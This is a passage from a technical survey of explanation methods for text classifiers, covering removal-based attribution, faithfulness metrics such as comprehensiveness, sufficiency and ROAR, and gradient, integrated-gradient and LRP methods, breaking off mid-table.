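The simplest remedy is to remove sentences or paragraphs instead of words. Suppose the forty-word document consists of four sentences of ten words each. Removing a sentence lowers the probability by 0.072, about fifteen times as much as removing a word. Explaining the document then takes five calls to the classifier instead of 41, and the remaining text is usually grammatical.

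The drawback is that the explanation no longer shows which words in a sentence mattered. And removing larger pieces helps with redundant evidence only if all the copies are in the same piece. If "excellent", "superb" and "wonderful" are in one sentence, removing that sentence changes the three-synonym classifier's label. If they are in three different sentences, each sentence gets a value of zero, just as each word did. In the election report, the copies were 27 pages apart.

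To remove copies that are far apart together, one must first find them. Yuan and colleagues automated this search with a model that processes both text and images. The model extracts the fact that a passage provides, along with its key numbers or phrases. A search then collects other passages that contain those numbers or phrases or resemble the fact, and the model checks whether each one states the same fact by itself. The procedure then masks the original passage and all the confirmed copies together.

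The three models tested with every method kept 76% to 86% of their correct answers when only the listed evidence was masked, 32% to 38% after the automatic procedure, and 20% to 24% when every annotated copy was masked. The automatic procedure therefore achieved 78% of the reduction that came from masking every annotated copy.

Masking every block of text that contained a key number or phrase, without checking the block, lowered survival further, to between 8% and 21%. But it covered three times as much of the page, and only 27% of the additional blocks were real copies, compared with 61% for the checked version. Numbers such as "41%" often recur with a different meaning. After so much masking, an answer may change because the model lost other information.

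Across whole documents, the checked version still missed about half of the pages that contained a copy. It also works only for evidence that someone can state as a fact, so it would not help with house style or with forty mildly positive words with different meanings.

### Removing many pieces at random

Random removals can reveal redundant passages without the copies having to be found first, because some versions of the text will lack all of them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *ContextCite* for language models that answer questions about a text. The method is closely related to LIME, but it removes each sentence with a probability of one half, weights all versions equally, and fits the additive formula to the log-odds of the original answer. As in LIME, a penalty can push small weights to zero, so the method can work with few versions. In one example,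 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 99 calls.

This saving depends on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues support this assumption by showing that few sentences are "relevant" to a typical statement. However, they call a sentence relevant only if removing it alone changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. This is a leave-one-out test, so it can miss redundant sentences. If many sentences each add a little, the penalty may also remove most of them from the explanation.

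When a fact appears more than once, the method splits the credit between the copies, as the linear fit did with the three synonyms. Yuan and colleagues observed this when they ran ContextCite with their text-only model. If the fact had a copy, the block of text with the listed evidence received about a third of the weight it received without one. Its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0, so a user who looked only at the top five blocks would often miss it. All the copies together received about as much weight as a single block did when the fact appeared only once, so grouping passages that say the same thing and adding up their weights would better show how much the fact mattered.

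Even so, random removals found more of the marked evidence than leave-one-out in Cheng and colleagues' tests. The table shows how often the highest-ranked passage was a marked one:

| Method | Jeff-1.1-Large | Gemma-4-31B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 32 versions | 62.6% | 54.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 78.4% | 62.9% |
| LIME, 32 versions | 78.9% | 66.2% |
| ContextCite, 128 versions | 86.4% | 79.2% |
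| Jevidence | 90.3% | 88.9% |

ContextCite outperformed leave-one-out by 5 to 16 points with all eight models for which Cheng and colleagues report both. For Gemma-4-31B-it, the gap was largest on questions about clinical trials, where ContextCite's top passage was a marked one 81.0% of the time, compared with 38.5% for leave-one-out. One possible reason is that trial reports tend to state their main finding several times.

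Removing several passages at once was not enough by itself to improve much on leave-one-out. LIME, with about as many calls as leave-one-out, did only slightly better, and Kernel SHAP did worse. Thirty-two versions of each document are few when the median document has 36 passages. ContextCite used four times as many versions and took roughly twice as long as leave-one-out. The relative difference in time would be larger for short texts, where leave-one-out needs only a few calls.

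### Looking for interactions

Another remedy is to measure directly how two pieces of text, A and B, affect each other. If v is the classifier's score and N the full text, their interaction is

v(N) − v(N without A) − v(N without B) + v(N without both).

The interaction is zero if the evidence in A and B is additive. It is −4 if A and B are the only two copies of a fact worth 4 points, because the score falls only when both are missing. It is +4 if the fact counts only when both are present. The sign therefore shows whether the two pieces are redundant or depend on each other.

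Testing pairs in this way fails when there are three copies. Removing any two changes nothing, so every pair has an interaction of zero, and only removing all three reveals the redundancy. A document with 36 passages has 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three. SPEX, a method from 2025, handles this many groups by removing many pieces at once and assuming that only a small share of the possible interactions matter. This assumption is reasonable for a fact that appears two or three times, but less so for ten synonyms, where every possible group of them interacts.

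Interactions between single words can also be hard to read. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. In its example, a fact-checking model checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a piece of evidence. A word-level explanation might link "USA" to "California", while a phrase-level one might make it much clearer why the evidence supports the claim by linking "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County".

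Pairs of phrases did best on most of the measures in the thesis, but there was a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and comprehensiveness, which is how far the predicted label's probability falls without the highlighted words. The phrases people would have chosen were not always those that mattered most to the model. Pairs link pieces of text that work together, like a claim and its evidence, but they are less useful for finding a second piece of evidence that would have been enough on its own.

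### Several explanations, or none

Users who want flip sets can ask for more than one. Comparing the three sets with "ac", "access" and "all" shows that the last word hardly matters and that the six shared words deserve more attention, which users could not tell from a single set. But even three sets may be a poor sample, because SEDC keeps extending the same partial explanation and so finds similar sets one after another.

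If evidence is spread over dozens of words, it is more informative to say that no small set of words would change the label if removed. For the forty-word document, an accurate explanation would be that all the words contribute equally, removing any ten lowers the score from 3.0 to 2.0, and changing the label takes 31 removals.

For a linear classifier, we can prove that removing any 30 words would not flip the label by checking that the score stays above the threshold without the 30 largest contributions. Failing to find a set of words that flips a neural network's label doesn't prove that none exists. Martens and Provost's partial explanations are useful here, as long as they include the score before and after the removal, so that readers can see how much evidence is left.

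Cheng and colleagues' additional tests would also work without human marks. After any method has highlighted passages, a user can make three more calls to the classifier: one with all the highlighted passages removed, one with only those passages, and one with the whole document removed. If the answer stays the same in the first two calls but changes in the third, more than one part of the document contains enough evidence for it. If the answer stays the same without the document, the highlighted passages may support it, but they weren't necessary for the classifier to give it.

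## How is faithfulness measured, and can the measures be trusted?

Most measures of faithfulness test an explanation in two ways, by deleting the words it highlights and by keeping only those words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned the results into two scores that have become standard. It is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. An explanation's agreement with those marks measures its plausibility. The faithfulness scores use only the classifier's output, not the marks.

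### Three common measures

Let p be the probability of the label that the classifier predicts for the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency score = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the classifier should lose confidence without the words it relied on. It should have a low sufficiency score, because those words alone should preserve most of the confidence. Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the classifier became more confident without those words.

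Suppose an explanation of the review "warm, funny, moving" highlights "warm" and "funny". Its comprehensiveness is 0.964 − 0.450 = 0.514 and its sufficiency score is 0.964 − 0.909 = 0.055. An explanation that highlights "funny" and "moving" does worse on both, with a comprehensiveness of about 0.27 and a sufficiency score of about 0.18.

Many methods score every word, so someone must decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues used either the average number of words that people had marked in the dataset or five cut-offs: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. For the cut-offs, they averaged the five drops in probability together with a zero for the full text. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) because it approximates the area above a curve that shows the probability falling as words are removed. They computed a matching average for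 sufficiency.

Other researchers average the drop in probability over every possible number of removed words. Removing "warm", then "funny", then "moving" lowers the probability by 0.179 after one word, 0.514 after two and 0.733 after three. The average drop is 0.475, or 0.356 if the full text is counted as a fourth level with a drop of 0. Papers differ on whether to count the full text and on the sign of the sufficiency score, so their figures are often not comparable.

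A third measure, from 2019, is the fraction of words that must be removed, in the order given by the explanation, to change the label. For the review, the fraction is 2/3 if the order begins with "warm" and "funny", and 1 if it begins with "moving". Lower is better, and a text whose label never changes gets a 1.

DeYoung and colleagues did not claim to have found the best measures, and they described the measurement of faithfulness as an open question.

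### Correct explanations with low scores

The scores depend on both the quality of the explanation and how the classifier combines evidence. Suppose a text contains "excellent", "superb", "wonderful" and 37 irrelevant words, and the classifier needs only one of the three synonyms. A correct ranking puts the synonyms first, but its comprehensiveness stays at zero for the first two removals and rises to 1 only after the third. An explanation that highlights "excellent" and "superb" therefore has the same comprehensiveness as one that highlights two irrelevant words.

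The sufficiency score does distinguish these two explanations. Keeping only "excellent" and "superb" leaves the output at 1, so they score 0, the best possible, while two irrelevant words score 1, the worst. Low values on both measures are a sign of redundant evidence, which anyone who reports only comprehensiveness will miss.

At ERASER's five cut-offs, a forty-word text loses 0, 2, 4, 8 and 20 words, since 1% of forty is less than half a word. The correct ranking of the synonyms has an average comprehensiveness of (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 0.5. For the document in which forty words each add 0.1 to the score, the average is only 0.05, however the words are ranked. The first explanation therefore scores ten times as high as the second, although both rankings are as good as possible.

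### Judging removal by removal

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that these tests are circular. If comprehensiveness removes a single word by deleting it, the result is exactly that word's leave-one-out value. The test then measures how similar one attribution method is to another, which is not the same as faithfulness.

They demonstrated the problem on a BERT classifier for film reviews by changing what happened to the words during the test. They compared leave-one-out, Kim and colleagues' averaging over likely words, and HEDGE, a method that splits a text into smaller and smaller phrases and tests each one by replacing the other words with padding tokens. Higher values are better:

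| Attribution method | Important words deleted | Important words replaced using BERT | Unimportant words padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Averaging over likely words | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method came first in the test that most resembled it. Pham and colleagues saw the same reversal between deletion and averaging. A researcher with a new method could therefore choose a test that favours it, perhaps without noticing. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to rank attribution methods.

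Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, draw almost the opposite conclusion. If researchers believe that comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, they should search for the explanation with the best scores and stop inventing other methods. Hase and colleagues had already used the two scores as targets for a search. Zhou and Shah use a beam search, which keeps a limited number of candidates at each step:

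1. Try every word in first place in the ranking.
2. Calculate comprehensiveness minus the sufficiency score for each partial ranking, and keep the 100 best.
3. Extend each of these by every possible next word, add the new result to its total, and again keep the 100 best.
4. Repeat until the rankings include every word.

On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, the search reached an average comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of the existing methods tested. Its sufficiency score was 0.020, compared with 0.033 for LIME. It took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME's 4.8. Keeping only one candidate at each step cut the time to 0.4 seconds and still gave a comprehensiveness of 0.717.

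Using both scores also helps when evidence is redundant. In the forty-word text with three synonyms, SEDC has nothing to guide its search, but the beam search immediately ranks a synonym first because keeping that word alone preserves the output.

A measure may stop being a good one once people optimise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Zhou and Shah checked for this in several ways. The search also did best on the flip fraction, which it had not optimised, with 25.2% of words removed compared with 28.1% for LIME. When random noise changed the order of the words, its scores declined only slightly faster than those of other methods, so they did not depend on a few unusual combinations. In planted-evidence tests, where the experimenters know which words matter, the search did about as well as the other methods overall but missed some kinds of evidence.

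These checks address the concern about overfitting better than the one about circularity, because the flip fraction is also measured by removing words. Whether the circularity matters depends on the claim. Deleting words is the right way to test whether a classifier's confidence falls without them, and searching for the largest fall is a reasonable way to find such words. Deletion is a weaker test of whether the classifier relied on those words when it processed the complete text.

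### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Subtracting one score from the other, as the beam search does, makes a weakness visible:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency score = p(highlighted words alone) − p(text without them)

The probability for the full text cancels out, so the combined measure depends only on the classifier's probabilities for two incomplete texts, at least one of which is usually unlike anything in its training data.

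Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by adding a second model to a BERT classifier. The second model was trained to tell whether an input was a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text with those words removed. Complete texts went to the original classifier. The system gave the original label a probability of 1 when the input was only the highlighted words, and 0 when those words had been removed.

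The system's predictions and explanations for complete film reviews stayed the same. But the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even words highlighted at random reached 0.65, more than any real method had scored without the trick. (The paper gives identical figures for random words on a second dataset, so one set may be a copying error.)

Ordinary classifiers don't contain a model built to cheat, and anyone who could inspect the system would find one. Ju and colleagues make this point about similar attacks on attribution methods, and see no good reason to treat a model as a black box. But the experiment shows that comprehensiveness can rise a lot without any change in how a classifier handles normal text. Differences in comprehensiveness between ordinary classifiers could arise the same way by accident.

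Using a separate model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. EVAL-X evaluates systems that select words and then classify the text from those words alone. It gives the selected words to an independent classifier trained on randomly masked texts. This should expose systems that encode the label in their selection, for example by selecting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. But Hsia and colleagues found that two simple codes of this kind could get the best possible score.

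### Comparing one model with another

Researchers also use these measures to claim that one model has more faithful explanations than another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why such comparisons can fail. Four invented classifiers each give a text of four words an output of 1. If we remove the words one by one and average the drops, the order of removal determines the result, but only within limits set by the classifier:

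| How the classifier computes its output | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for the four words | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the four words | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Adds 0.7 for word 1 or 2, and 0.3 for word 3 or 4 | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Adds 0.7 for words 1 and 2 together, and 0.3 for words 3 and 4 together | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The highest average is the best possible comprehensiveness. The lowest is the best possible sufficiency score, because removing the least important words first is the same as keeping the most important ones. Listing the true weights explains the first two classifiers perfectly, but the comprehensiveness of this explanation is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The second score is higher only because that classifier relies mostly on one word.

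Real classifiers differ at least as much. On Yelp reviews of up to 12 words, the highest possible comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences, including the one by Hase and colleagues, that had compared models without accounting for this difference. Edin and colleagues say the conclusions of those studies may be wrong.

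Their remedy is to report where a score lies between the two limits for the same model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

This follows the published algorithm because the paper's formula mistakenly subtracts the highest value in the numerator. A perfect explanation of either additive classifier now has a comprehensiveness of 1.

Finding the limits exactly means comparing every order of removal, and twelve words can be removed in about 479 million orders. These orders produce only 4,096 different versions of the text, so a program that stores the results can make far fewer calls to the classifier. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search like Zhou and Shah's. With five candidates per step, a text of 100 words took about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. News articles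 needed 1,000 candidates per step before the limits became stable.

Normalising often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed which method scored best for a given model. On news articles, the comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalising had a correlation of 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On longer Yelp reviews, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.97. Some gaps between models remained after normalising. The best method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the methods' assumptions fit RoBERTa less well, but they have not tested this.

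Normalising cannot help when the two limits are equal. In the document with forty equally weighted words, every order gives the same average, so the formula divides zero by zero. The same happens with a text that contains only the three synonyms. Normalising also doesn't remove the circularity, because it defines a perfect score as the best that any order of removal can achieve.

### Faithful explanation or fragile classifier?

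A classifier whose label flips after one or two removals scores well on the flip fraction, but its label may simply be easy to change. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) studied BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four tasks. They ranked the words with a gradient-based method and replaced them one by one with the symbol for an unknown word until the label changed. Their measure, fidelity, is 1 minus the average flip fraction, so higher is better.

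In one example, a BERT classifier was 99% confident that a phrase about "beautiful images and solemn words" was positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered its confidence to 72%. Masking two more words raised it to 95%, although only the word "words" was left. The predicted label never changed, so the explanation got the worst possible score even though it had found the words that mattered most.

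BERT and RoBERTa were about equally accurate at detecting toxic language in Wikipedia comments, but BERT had a fidelity of 30.4% and RoBERTa 11.8%. RoBERTa's label never changed as words were removed for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. Since those comments count as zero, the remaining 14% must have had an average fidelity of 11.8 / 0.14, or about 84%. The same calculation gives about 33% for BERT. So when the label did change, it changed after far fewer removals for RoBERTa than for BERT, even though RoBERTa's overall fidelity was lower.

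About 91% of the Wikipedia comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment should rarely make it toxic. The classifier is therefore usually right to keep the label, but doing so worsens the score on this measure. Martens and Provost excluded default labels from their flip sets for much the same reason.

Crothers and colleagues compare the test to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes small changes to a text to fool a classifier. In a news item about a recall vote in Venezuela, masking "vote" changed the label from world news to business news. An attack caused the same change by replacing "vote" with "election". Crothers and colleagues therefore prefer to call what the test measures "sensitivity to iterative masking". They also found that fidelity was usually higher on texts that an attacker had already altered. For BERT's film-review classifier, it was 49% on normal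 texts and between 69% and 88% on altered ones, depending on the attack. This is probably because an attack concentrates its effect in a few words, and masking those words restores the original label.

This doesn't make the explanation of the Venezuelan item wrong, because the label did depend on "vote", and a faithful explanation of a fragile classifier should show that it is fragile. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the classifier is easier to interpret than one whose label stays the same after the change. Crothers and colleagues accept such measures for comparing explanations of the same model, but not for comparing models.

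### Removing words and retraining

All these scores share the problem of broken inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed to avoid it by training a new model on the altered data. The method, ROAR (remove and retrain), was designed for images. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text as follows:

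1. Train a classifier and use an attribution method to rank the words in every training and test text.
2. Mask the top 10% of words in all the texts.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts and measure its accuracy on the masked test texts.
4. Do the same with the top 20%, 30% and so on.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with words masked at random.

If accuracy falls further than it does with random masking, the attribution method identified words that carried useful information. The new classifier was trained on masked text, so the fall cannot be due to masks being unfamiliar.

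A poor result in ROAR, where accuracy hardly falls after retraining, can mean either that the method is unfaithful or that the data contain redundant evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a method may correctly report that the classifier relies on "great". But once "great" is masked, a new classifier can learn to use "liked", so accuracy hardly falls. The 2018 paper acknowledged that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone.

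Madsen and colleagues address this with recursive ROAR. After each round, they apply the attribution method to the newly trained classifier and mask the next 10% according to the new ranking. If the new classifier has switched to relying on "liked", a faithful method should now rank "liked" highly, so the next round removes it.

On artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information, Recursive ROAR gave the same result as removing those four first, while ordinary ROAR did not. The difference also appeared in hospital records used to detect diabetes, which are long and repetitive. On these records, a simple gradient method did better than random masking only when the ranking was repeated.

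To summarise the results, Madsen and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of words masked and calculate

(area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked).

A value of 0 means no better than random, and a negative value means worse.

Repeating the ranking helps when a classifier uses one piece of evidence and ignores its duplicates. It may not help a method that gives all the duplicates a value of zero, as leave-one-out does with the three synonyms, because it never ranks them highly. Masking 10% of the words at a time can also remove several duplicates, or none, before the next ranking. Removing one word per round would be more precise, but each round requires training another classifier.

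Masking can also reveal the correct label. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and the attribution method ranks it highly only in those. After it is masked there, any remaining "and" indicates a negative review, so the new classifier may become more accurate as more words are masked. Madsen and colleagues observed such a rise in one artificial task. They argue that this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

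Hsia and colleagues make the common objection that retraining changes the model being explained. Madsen and colleagues agree that their test evaluates a type of model on a task and cannot be used to judge the explanations of one particular trained classifier.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that an explanation can do well on a score based on a new model's accuracy without reflecting the original model at all, because such a score measures how much information about the correct label has been lost. In a minimal example, the label always equals the first of two random features. Half of the explanations point to the first feature and half to the second, depending on the model. Overwriting them all to point to the first improves the ROAR result, although the explanations then contain no information about the models.

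The same effect appeared with real images. Blurring the maps that mark important pixels cannot add information about the model, but one kind of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. With blurred maps, ROAR removes solid patches instead of scattered dots, which destroys more of the information in a picture. With half of each bird photograph removed at random, accuracy was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed one rectangle.

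Song and colleagues did not test text, which has no exact equivalent of blurring, but the argument about lost information still applies to it. A list of sentiment words taken from a dictionary, without running the classifier, would probably do well in ROAR on film reviews. A good result is therefore evidence that the highlighted words are informative about the label, but only indirect evidence that a particular classifier used them.

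### Removing part of each word

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes another alternative, which needs no retraining. The paper points out that comprehensiveness treats all highlighted words alike, even if the explanation gives one of them ten times the importance of another. Its method, soft erasure, removes part of each word instead. A neural network represents a token as a list of several hundred numbers. If an explanation gives a token an importance a between 0 and 1, soft comprehensiveness sets each of its numbers to zero with probability a, while soft sufficiency keeps each number with probability a. The test includes every word, so nobody has to choose a cut-off.

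They also rescale the results by the drop in probability for a blank input, so that higher is better for both measures:

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / drop for a blank input

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency score / drop for a blank input

Drops below zero count as zero. With ordinary removal and an empty review as the blank input, highlighting "warm" and "funny" gives scores of 0.514 / 0.733 = 0.70 and 1 − (0.055 / 0.733) = 0.92.

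To compare the measures, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each one gave a real explanation a better score than a random one. Across four datasets and five attribution methods, the results were:

| Measure | Ordinary removal | Soft erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 39.4% | 52.9% |
| Sufficiency | 34.9% | 46.2% |

Soft erasure did better on average, though not on every dataset. Even the better results are poor, since random guessing would score 50%. Ties may partly explain the low scores, because the formula counts them as failures. The comparison also assumes that a real explanation is always more faithful than a random one, which isn't true when all the words in a document matter equally.

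Zhao and Aletras's soft erasure reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but doesn't remove it, because a token with half its numbers missing is not a real word either. An explanation that gives every word an importance of 1 also gets a perfect score on both tests while explaining nothing, since it erases the whole text in the comprehensiveness test and keeps the whole text in the sufficiency test. In one of their examples, a news item whose words had nearly equal importance scored 0.997 and 0.962 with soft erasure, compared with 0.186 and 0.016 with ordinary removal. Zhao and Aletras present this as an advantage for evidence that is evenly spread, but the flaw in the formula could produce the same result. Making the importance values add up to 1 would fix the flaw, but each word in a forty-word text with equal values would then lose only 2.5% of its numbers in the comprehensiveness test,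 which might be too little to change the output.

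## How do gradient and attention methods work, and when do they agree with removal?

Removing words requires only a classifier's output, but each removal takes another call to the classifier. Someone with access to the inside of a neural network can use other methods, such as computing how sensitive the output is to each word, tracing the score back through the layers, or reading the attention weights that the network already produces. Most of these methods take one or two passes through the network, however long the text is. They give the same values as removal for some simple classifiers, but very different values for others.

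### Gradients

A gradient is a slope. It measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. For the three-word review, let x_warm be 1 if "warm" is present and 0 if it is missing, and likewise for the other words. The score is then

−1.2 + 2 · x_warm + 1.5 · x_funny + 1 · x_moving,

and its slope for "warm" is 2. A neural network needs one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass, from the output to the inputs, to compute all the slopes. Training software does this automatically, but someone who can only send texts to a classifier cannot.

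A network represents each token as a list of several hundred numbers, and each number has its own slope. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to combine a token's slopes. One adds up their absolute values or their squares, so the result is never negative and doesn't show whether the word counts for or against the label. The other, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by its number and adds up the products.

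*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to explain the difference between the plain gradient and gradient times input. Someone has put $100,000 into the first, which returns 1.05 times the money, and $1,000 into the second, which returns 10 times. The plain gradient is larger for the second, so the next dollar should go there. Gradient times input gives each investment's contribution to the final capital, which is $105,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second. A reader who asks why a text got its label usually wants to know how much each word contributed.

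Gradient times input estimates the effect of replacing a word's vector with zeros, assuming that the slope stays constant. This assumption holds for the review's score, so the method gives 2, 1.5 and 1, exactly the leave-one-out values. It doesn't hold for the probability, because the slope of the sigmoid, σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), changes with the score. At a score of 3.3 the slope is only 0.034, so gradient times input gives 0.069, 0.051 and 0.034, while removal gives 0.179, 0.106 and 0.056. The order is the same, but the gradient values are smaller because the gradient measures the slope only at 3.3, and removing "warm" lowers the score to 1.3, where the curve is much steeper.

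### Integrated gradients

The three-synonym classifier is harder for gradients. We can write it as

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃),

where each x is 1 if that synonym is present. With all three present the sum is 3, and a small change leaves it far above 1. The output is flat there, so every gradient is 0, and so is every gradient times input.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use almost the same function, with one input, to argue that plain gradients are inadequate. Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, which is an input meant to contain no information, and moves in a straight line to the real input. If x is the real input, b the baseline and α the fraction of the way travelled, the value for input i is

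IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ [slope of f for input i at b + α(x − b)] dα.

Integrated gradients moves the input along a straight line from a baseline to the embeddings of the actual text. For each number in a token's embedding, it multiplies the average slope of the model's output with respect to that number along the line by how much the number changed. The token's score is the sum of these products.

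The values always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. For the three synonyms and a blank baseline, the sum inside the function is 3α. The slope is 1 until α reaches 1/3 and 0 afterwards, so each synonym gets 1/3, the same as its Shapley value.

Integrated gradients also correct for the flat part of the sigmoid. On the review's probability, the results are:

| Method | warm | funny | moving | Total |
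|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.069 | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.154 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.179 | 0.106 | 0.056 | 0.340 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.326 | 0.244 | 0.163 | 0.733 |
| Shapley value | 0.336 | 0.242 | 0.155 | 0.733 |

The last two rows differ slightly because integrated gradients add all the words gradually and at the same rate, while Shapley values add whole words one after another. The integrated gradients values here therefore stay proportional to the weights. In the document of forty equally weighted words, both methods give each word 0.017 of the probability, while gradient times input gives it less than 0.005.

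A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend comparing the total with f(x) − f(b) and adding points if the two differ. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass, whereas leave-one-out takes 41 forward passes in all for a forty-word text. Integrated gradients therefore often need more computation on short texts and save computation only on long ones.

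### Inputs that are not text

The 1/3 for each synonym comes entirely from the first third of the line, where every synonym is less than one-third present. The method avoids the flat region by measuring the classifier on inputs that no user could send, since a text either contains a word or doesn't.

Integrated gradients can give different scores for two classifiers that agree on every possible text. A second classifier, min(1, 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃), agrees with the first because any one synonym is still enough. Along the line, its sum is 4α, which reaches 1 when α is 1/4, so integrated gradients give the first synonym 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Leave-one-out and Shapley values are the same for both classifiers, since they depend only on real combinations of words.

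In a neural network, the points on the line are lists of numbers between a real word and the baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) notes that these points may lie far from any word in the vocabulary. The baseline often isn't text either. Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros, which they acknowledge isn't a valid input to a text network. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so a word with no importance would naturally be all zeros.

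Other researchers use the mask token, a padding token or an average of the word vectors as the baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists all three among its four options for a RoBERTa classifier and warns that only a suitable baseline gives reliable values. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) counts eight versions of the method from three choices: zeros or a special token as the baseline, 100 or 1,000 steps, and the score or the probability as the output. Choosing the baseline, where the line starts, therefore raises the same problem as choosing what should replace a removed word.

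Researchers have also tried to keep the path closer to real language. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) allows the path to bend so that its points can be near actual words. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the resulting sentences can mean something different from the original. Its method moves one word at a time from the baseline to its real value and leaves the other words unchanged.

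That solution makes the inputs more natural by keeping the rest of the sentence intact, but integrated gradients then no longer reveals redundant evidence. By completeness, the values along such a path add up to the output for the full text minus the output with that one word replaced by the baseline, which is the word's leave-one-out value. For each of the three synonyms, this value is again 0.

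Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line by arguing that it is the only path that always gives equal values to inputs with equal roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and gives other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. Such proofs show which method meets certain conditions, but not whether those conditions suit a reader's question about a text.

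### Tracing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the score among the words by working back through the network. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, adapted it to text classifiers:

1. Run the text through the network and take the label's score as the total relevance.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its value.
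3. Repeat this layer by layer until the relevance reaches the input.
4. Add up the relevance of all the numbers that represent each word.

If z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, the rule in step 2 is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j,

with a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The total stays the same in every layer, so the words' values add up to the score, apart from whatever share goes to the network's biases.

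Even for the three-word review, the LRP result depends on how the bias is treated. If the bias keeps its own share of −1.2, LRP gives the words 2, 1.5 and 1, the same as removal. Arras, Horn and colleagues spread the bias evenly over the inputs, which would give 1.6, 1.1 and 0.6. These values add up to the full score of 3.3, but they no longer show how much the score changes when a word is removed.

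Their network also used max-pooling, which means it searched the text for certain patterns and kept only the strongest match for each. LRP gives all the relevance to that match. If a network detected the three synonyms this way, the one with the strongest match would get all the relevance, even though removing it would change nothing. LRP follows the computation for the complete text, so unlike removal, it can show which synonym the network used.

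The price is that LRP depends on how someone has built the network. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP, a recent version for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, gives each factor of a product half the relevance. The result depends on which multiplication comes first:

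| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 |
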